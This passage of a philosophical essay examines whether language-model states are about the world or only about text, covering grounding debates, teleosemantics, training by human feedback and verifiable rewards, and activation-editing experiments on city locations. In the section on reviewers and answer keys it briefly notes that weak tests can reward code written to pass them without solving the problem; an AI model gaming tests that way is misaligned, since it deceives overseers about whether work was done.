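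Williams points out that the octopus story is most persuasive if a state can be about a thing only through causal or informational links to it. The octopus has no such links to coconuts, so on that premise none of its states can be about coconuts. Søgaard notes that inferring "the trained system has only form" from "the training objective concerns only form" requires a further premise, that syntax cannot be enough for semantics, which he regards as an empirical claim that might be false. Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for a closely related inference, that a language model only predicts tokens because pretraining minimises errors in predicting the next token. The objective shaped the system but does not fully describe what the system does.

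These replies show that the argument is incomplete, but they don't show that the octopus's states have content. A defender of that claim has to show either that text provides the causal links or that a state can have content without them.

### Uranium by hearsay

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that text provides the links. They start from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's puzzle about classical AI. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, but every definition leads only to more symbols. The same worry arises for language models, which compute with vectors instead of symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding" and argue that only *referential* grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about, bears on the problem. Cojocariu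 (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees on this point but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, against a common assumption, that adding pictures, sound or a body would not solve the problem. They imagine a "sensorigraph" that records what people see, hear and do over a lifetime, and a network that learns to predict the next stretch of such recordings. The network would link the word "coconut" to the look of coconuts and to the movements of people who open them, but it would still learn only from records of other people's dealings with the world. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière treat this as a difference of degree.

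Chen, Yuan and colleagues, in *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, trained a network to predict Othello moves from images of the board as well as lists of moves. It predicted moves better than networks trained on one type of input, and its internal states were more robust to irrelevant changes. But the task was still to predict the next move, so on theories that tie content to the task, the images need not have changed what the states are about.

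Coelho Mollo and Millière give more weight to hearsay. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still have thoughts about it because they learned of it from others, in a chain that leads back to the uranium itself. People write as they do partly because of how the world is, so text carries information about the world, and a language model is one more link in the chain. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), requires that a system's states stand in suitable causal-informational relations to the world and that a history of selection has given them the function of carrying that information.

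Williams doubts that indirect information is enough. A state may correlate with the word "coconut", but people often use the word when there are no coconuts nearby, because they talk about absent, past, imaginary and merely possible things. This looks like a serious difficulty for a state that is supposed to signal that a coconut is present. It is less serious for lasting facts, such as which city is a country's capital, because even novels reflect them consistently. In a blog post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge another weakness in the comparison with hearsay, which is that people depend on testimony for only some of what they know, while a language model depends on it for everything.

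Both sides agree that a structural match is not enough by itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a possible exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other expressions.

### If the capital moved to Kraków

Williams takes the other route and asks what a state could represent through an exploited correspondence, without requiring a causal link to the thing itself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

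1. A state represents what it corresponds to only if that correspondence helps to explain the system's success.
2. What counts as success depends on the system's task.
3. The task depends on which outcomes the system's training stabilised, as on Shea's theory.
4. So whether a match with the world or a match with text fixes the content depends partly on how the system was trained.

The problem from the octopus example arises again at the second step. The model takes in and produces only text, so it is not obvious how a match between its internal states and anything other than text could explain its success. Williams replies that people can describe the same behaviour as answering questions or as predicting words, and that the two descriptions set different standards for success.

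To show the difference, he supposes that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, nobody retrains the model, and most people go on writing "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write.

Suppose 95% of new sentences that begin "The capital of Poland is" still continue with "Warsaw" and 5% with "Kraków". One model gives the two words exactly these probabilities, while a better-informed model gives "Warsaw" 5% and "Kraków" 95%.

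| Probabilities the model gives | Average loss in predicting the text | Chance of naming the real capital |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw 95%, Kraków 5% | 0.29 bits | 5% |
| Warsaw 5%, Kraków 95% | 4.11 bits | 95% |

The better-informed model is a much worse predictor. If training rewarded only prediction, its knowledge of the move would count as a fault.

Williams chooses between the two descriptions by looking at what drove the changes in the weights. In pretraining, the algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that comes next. It does not check whether the most likely continuation is true. Pretraining therefore stabilises likely continuations, which are often true as a side effect.

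Many chatbots are then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide the chatbot's further training. Developers may ask the reviewers to judge whether answers are helpful, honest and harmless, so an answer can lose because it is false. Williams concludes that a model trained this way can have the task of giving true answers, and answering "Warsaw" would then be a failure at that task.

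The fact that Warsaw is Poland's capital is among the causes of the model's weights, because it led people to write "Warsaw". But for Williams, this cause comes too early. A frog's snapping stabilises because the frog then swallows something nutritious, whereas after a model's prediction, the algorithm compares it with a token. The fact about Poland as a cause of the text can satisfy Coelho Mollo and Millière's condition about information, but they also require selection to have favoured the state for carrying information about Poland and not just about sentences.

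Other accounts decide differently whether the state is about the world or text. If Neander's theory of sensory states applied here, the state would be about words, because words cause it. Harding lets the experimenter stipulate the task, so the same state could be about Poland in one study and about text in another. Williams wants a task that does not depend on anyone's choice of description, so he turns to training. For Richmond, "it represents the capital" and "it represents what people write" would be two models of the same mechanism, and a researcher could keep whichever explained more.

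### Facts as a step towards likely words

Even if a model's only task is to predict text, some of its states may be about the world. Williams imagines a prompt that calls for text in the style of someone who is bad at geography. A model could first work out the real capital and then adjust its answer to what such a person would probably write. The intermediate state would do its job only if it matched the facts, even though the output would often be false. But a model could also go straight from the prompt to the likely word, using associations between country names and city names. The task is the same in both cases, so knowing the task does not reveal which mechanism the model uses.

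To illustrate the indirect route, suppose a clerk recorded the Othello games used for training and, one time in ten, mistakenly wrote down the square to the right of the player's move. A network trained to predict these records would do better if it worked out which moves were legal and then shifted some of the probability one square to the right. Its board code would help it predict the faulty records only as long as the code matched the real board.

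The program that generated the synthetic training games had to keep track of the board to know which moves were legal, so its record of the board helped cause the text, even though those games had no discs and none of the training games had a careless clerk. Coelho Mollo and Millière use board games as their best example of how text prediction alone might give a state content beyond text. They make this claim tentatively and expect it to hold mainly in domains with formal rules. Their caution seems right, because the list of moves in a legal game of Othello can't contradict the board, whereas people often write false things about Poland.

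### Reviewers, answer keys and tools

Human feedback is the clearest case for Williams and for Coelho Mollo and Millière, but it connects a model to the facts only through what reviewers believe. A reviewer who had missed the news about Kraków would reward "Warsaw". Strictly, the feedback stabilises agreement with reviewers. Such agreement is still closer to truth than text prediction is, because a conscientious reviewer checks facts and corrects mistaken verdicts. The next-token loss rewards a common falsehood as readily as a common truth.

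Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, objects that engineers also select the internal states of a PID controller because those states guide successful behaviour. A PID controller is a simple device that can, for example, keep an oven at a set temperature, and people also judge whether it succeeds. A teleosemanticist can accept the comparison and say that the controller's states have modest content. Anyone who shares Ramsey's view of detectors will take it as a reason to require more than selection for representation.

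Søgaard asks us to suppose that a pretrained model goes through fine-tuning on human feedback but is already so good that its weights don't change. If reference depends on feedback, the fine-tuned model refers to the world, while an identical copy saved the day before does not. He directs this objection at Coelho Mollo and Millière and at the philosopher Patrick Butlin, but it also applies to Williams. Defenders of historical theories already accept this kind of result for Swampman, and they can reply that the fine-tuned model's weights survived a test that would have changed them if they had led to false answers. Still, it is odd that surviving a test should change what a state is about without changing any weights.

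Developers now also train models on answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems with known answers and code that has to pass a set of tests. This removes the reviewer's beliefs from each judgement, but whether it gives a model a truth-tracking task depends on the checker. Code passes a thorough set of tests because of what happens when it runs, whatever people believe about it. But if an answer key lists "Warsaw" as the capital of Poland and the capital moves, training will keep rewarding "Warsaw" until somebody updates the key. Weak tests can similarly reward code that was written to pass them without solving the problem.

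Training with tools can tie a model's states to the world more directly. Suppose a model sends letters on a user's behalf, and training rewards it only when a letter to the Polish government arrives. After the government's move, letters to Warsaw come back undelivered, whatever people keep writing about the capital. The match between the model's state and the government's actual location would then explain the model's success, and by Williams's argument that state would have content about Poland without a reviewer being involved. But this holds only for states that contribute to the rewarded behaviour. A state for the capital of Peru that plays no part in delivering letters would not gain content this way. And if the letters go through a simulated post office, success depends on the simulator's settings, which may be out of date just as an answer key may be.

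Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly hold that attaching a language model to a robot does not by itself give the model's states new content. They see more promise in recent robotic models trained on a combination of images, language, and the robot's body position and actions, because this training can favour states for helping the robot achieve particular results. They also ask what carries the content when a language model is combined with memory, search and other tools. If a search corrects "Warsaw" to "Kraków" before the letter goes out, the combined system may keep track of Poland while the state inside the language model still only predicts what people write.

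### Tightening one match at a time

Williams thinks his proposed test for success relevance could settle whether any particular state is about the world or the text. An experimenter would separately tighten the match with the real capitals and the match with the word statistics, and see which change improves the model's success more. If the experimenter loosened each match instead, loosening the one the model exploits should reduce its success more.

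The measure of success has to fit the model's training. A model trained only to predict text should be judged by the probability it gives to the words people actually write, and one trained to give true answers by how often its answers are true.

Even when only text prediction counts as success, a pure predictor's states can turn out to be about the world. Suppose a layer holds facts, and later layers turn those facts into likely words. "Nigeria" may well occur more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja", the actual capital, and the later layers adjust for such patterns. If an experimenter moves the activation for Nigeria's capital towards Lagos, the later layers will still make that adjustment, so the predictions are adjusted twice. Predictions should therefore improve more when the layer matches the real capitals. If the layer instead holds word associations that later layers use unchanged,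 moving the activation towards Lagos should improve predictions.

The comparison would be hard to make fairly. Both changes must be about the same size, or the larger one will have the larger effect regardless of what the model uses. Both must also keep the activations within their natural range. The answer may differ between layers, with early layers holding associations and later ones holding something closer to facts. A negative result at one layer would therefore not be enough to draw a conclusion about the whole model.

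### Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

*More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) carried out part of this experiment, following up the linear probes of place names in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. As described earlier, it moved a probe's readings of cities' latitude and longitude towards or away from the correct values in DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion).

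In one set of tests, Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict a city's country from the model's last layer. Moving the readings closer to the truth made the classifier more accurate, moving them away made it less accurate, and random changes had no effect. When they moved the reading for Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change the answer. But the classifier, like a probe, is a consumer that the experimenters added, so these results show what information is available in the last layer, not what the model does with it.

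Their other test avoids that problem. They gave GPT-Neo sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of", changed the activation for the city's name at layer 12, and let the model predict the next word.

| Change over 80 steps | Towards the true location | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (top prediction) | +0.0018 | −0.4959 |
| Right country among the top five | +0.0035 | −0.6984 |
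| Average score of the right country | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

The improvements are tiny, but they were statistically significant across 100 repetitions. The losses are so large that accuracy fell almost to zero.

Williams welcomes the experiment but gives two reasons why it does not settle what the states are about. First, neither model was trained on human feedback, so he thinks success should be measured by the probability the models give to the words people write. Chen and colleagues instead counted true answers. Second, they varied only the match with real geography. To show that the models exploit this match, they needed to compare it with a rival, such as the pattern of which place names occur together.

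The second reason is more serious. People who complete a sentence about where Paris is will nearly always write the true country, so scoring the same edits by likelihood would probably change little. But a space of word associations could also produce all of these results. Texts about Buenos Aires mention Argentina and Brazil far more than Japan, so moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires in such a space should shift the scores in the same way.

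The size of the losses is also weaker evidence than it looks. Steps towards the true location have a fixed target, but eighty steps away from it can push an activation well outside its natural range, where many things besides geography may go wrong. It is somewhat reassuring that random changes had no effect on the classifier, but that control was part of the other test.

Chen and colleagues cite another result as evidence that the models go beyond statistics. An ordinary error measure treats longitudes of 179° east and 179° west as 358° apart, although they are only 2° apart on the globe. When the probes were trained with a measure based on distances over the Earth's surface, edits with those probes improved the DeBERTa classifier's accuracy by a further 0.025. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the model has knowledge of the Earth's geometry. A simpler explanation is that a probe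 trained with a sensible error measure gives better directions for editing, whatever the activations are about.

The missing comparison would not be hard to set up, because the word vectors that Barenholtz tested already give a rough map of the world derived from text alone. An experimenter could take the places where this map and the atlas disagree most, move each place's activation the same distance towards its position in one or the other, and see which change makes GPT-Neo better at predicting what people write next.
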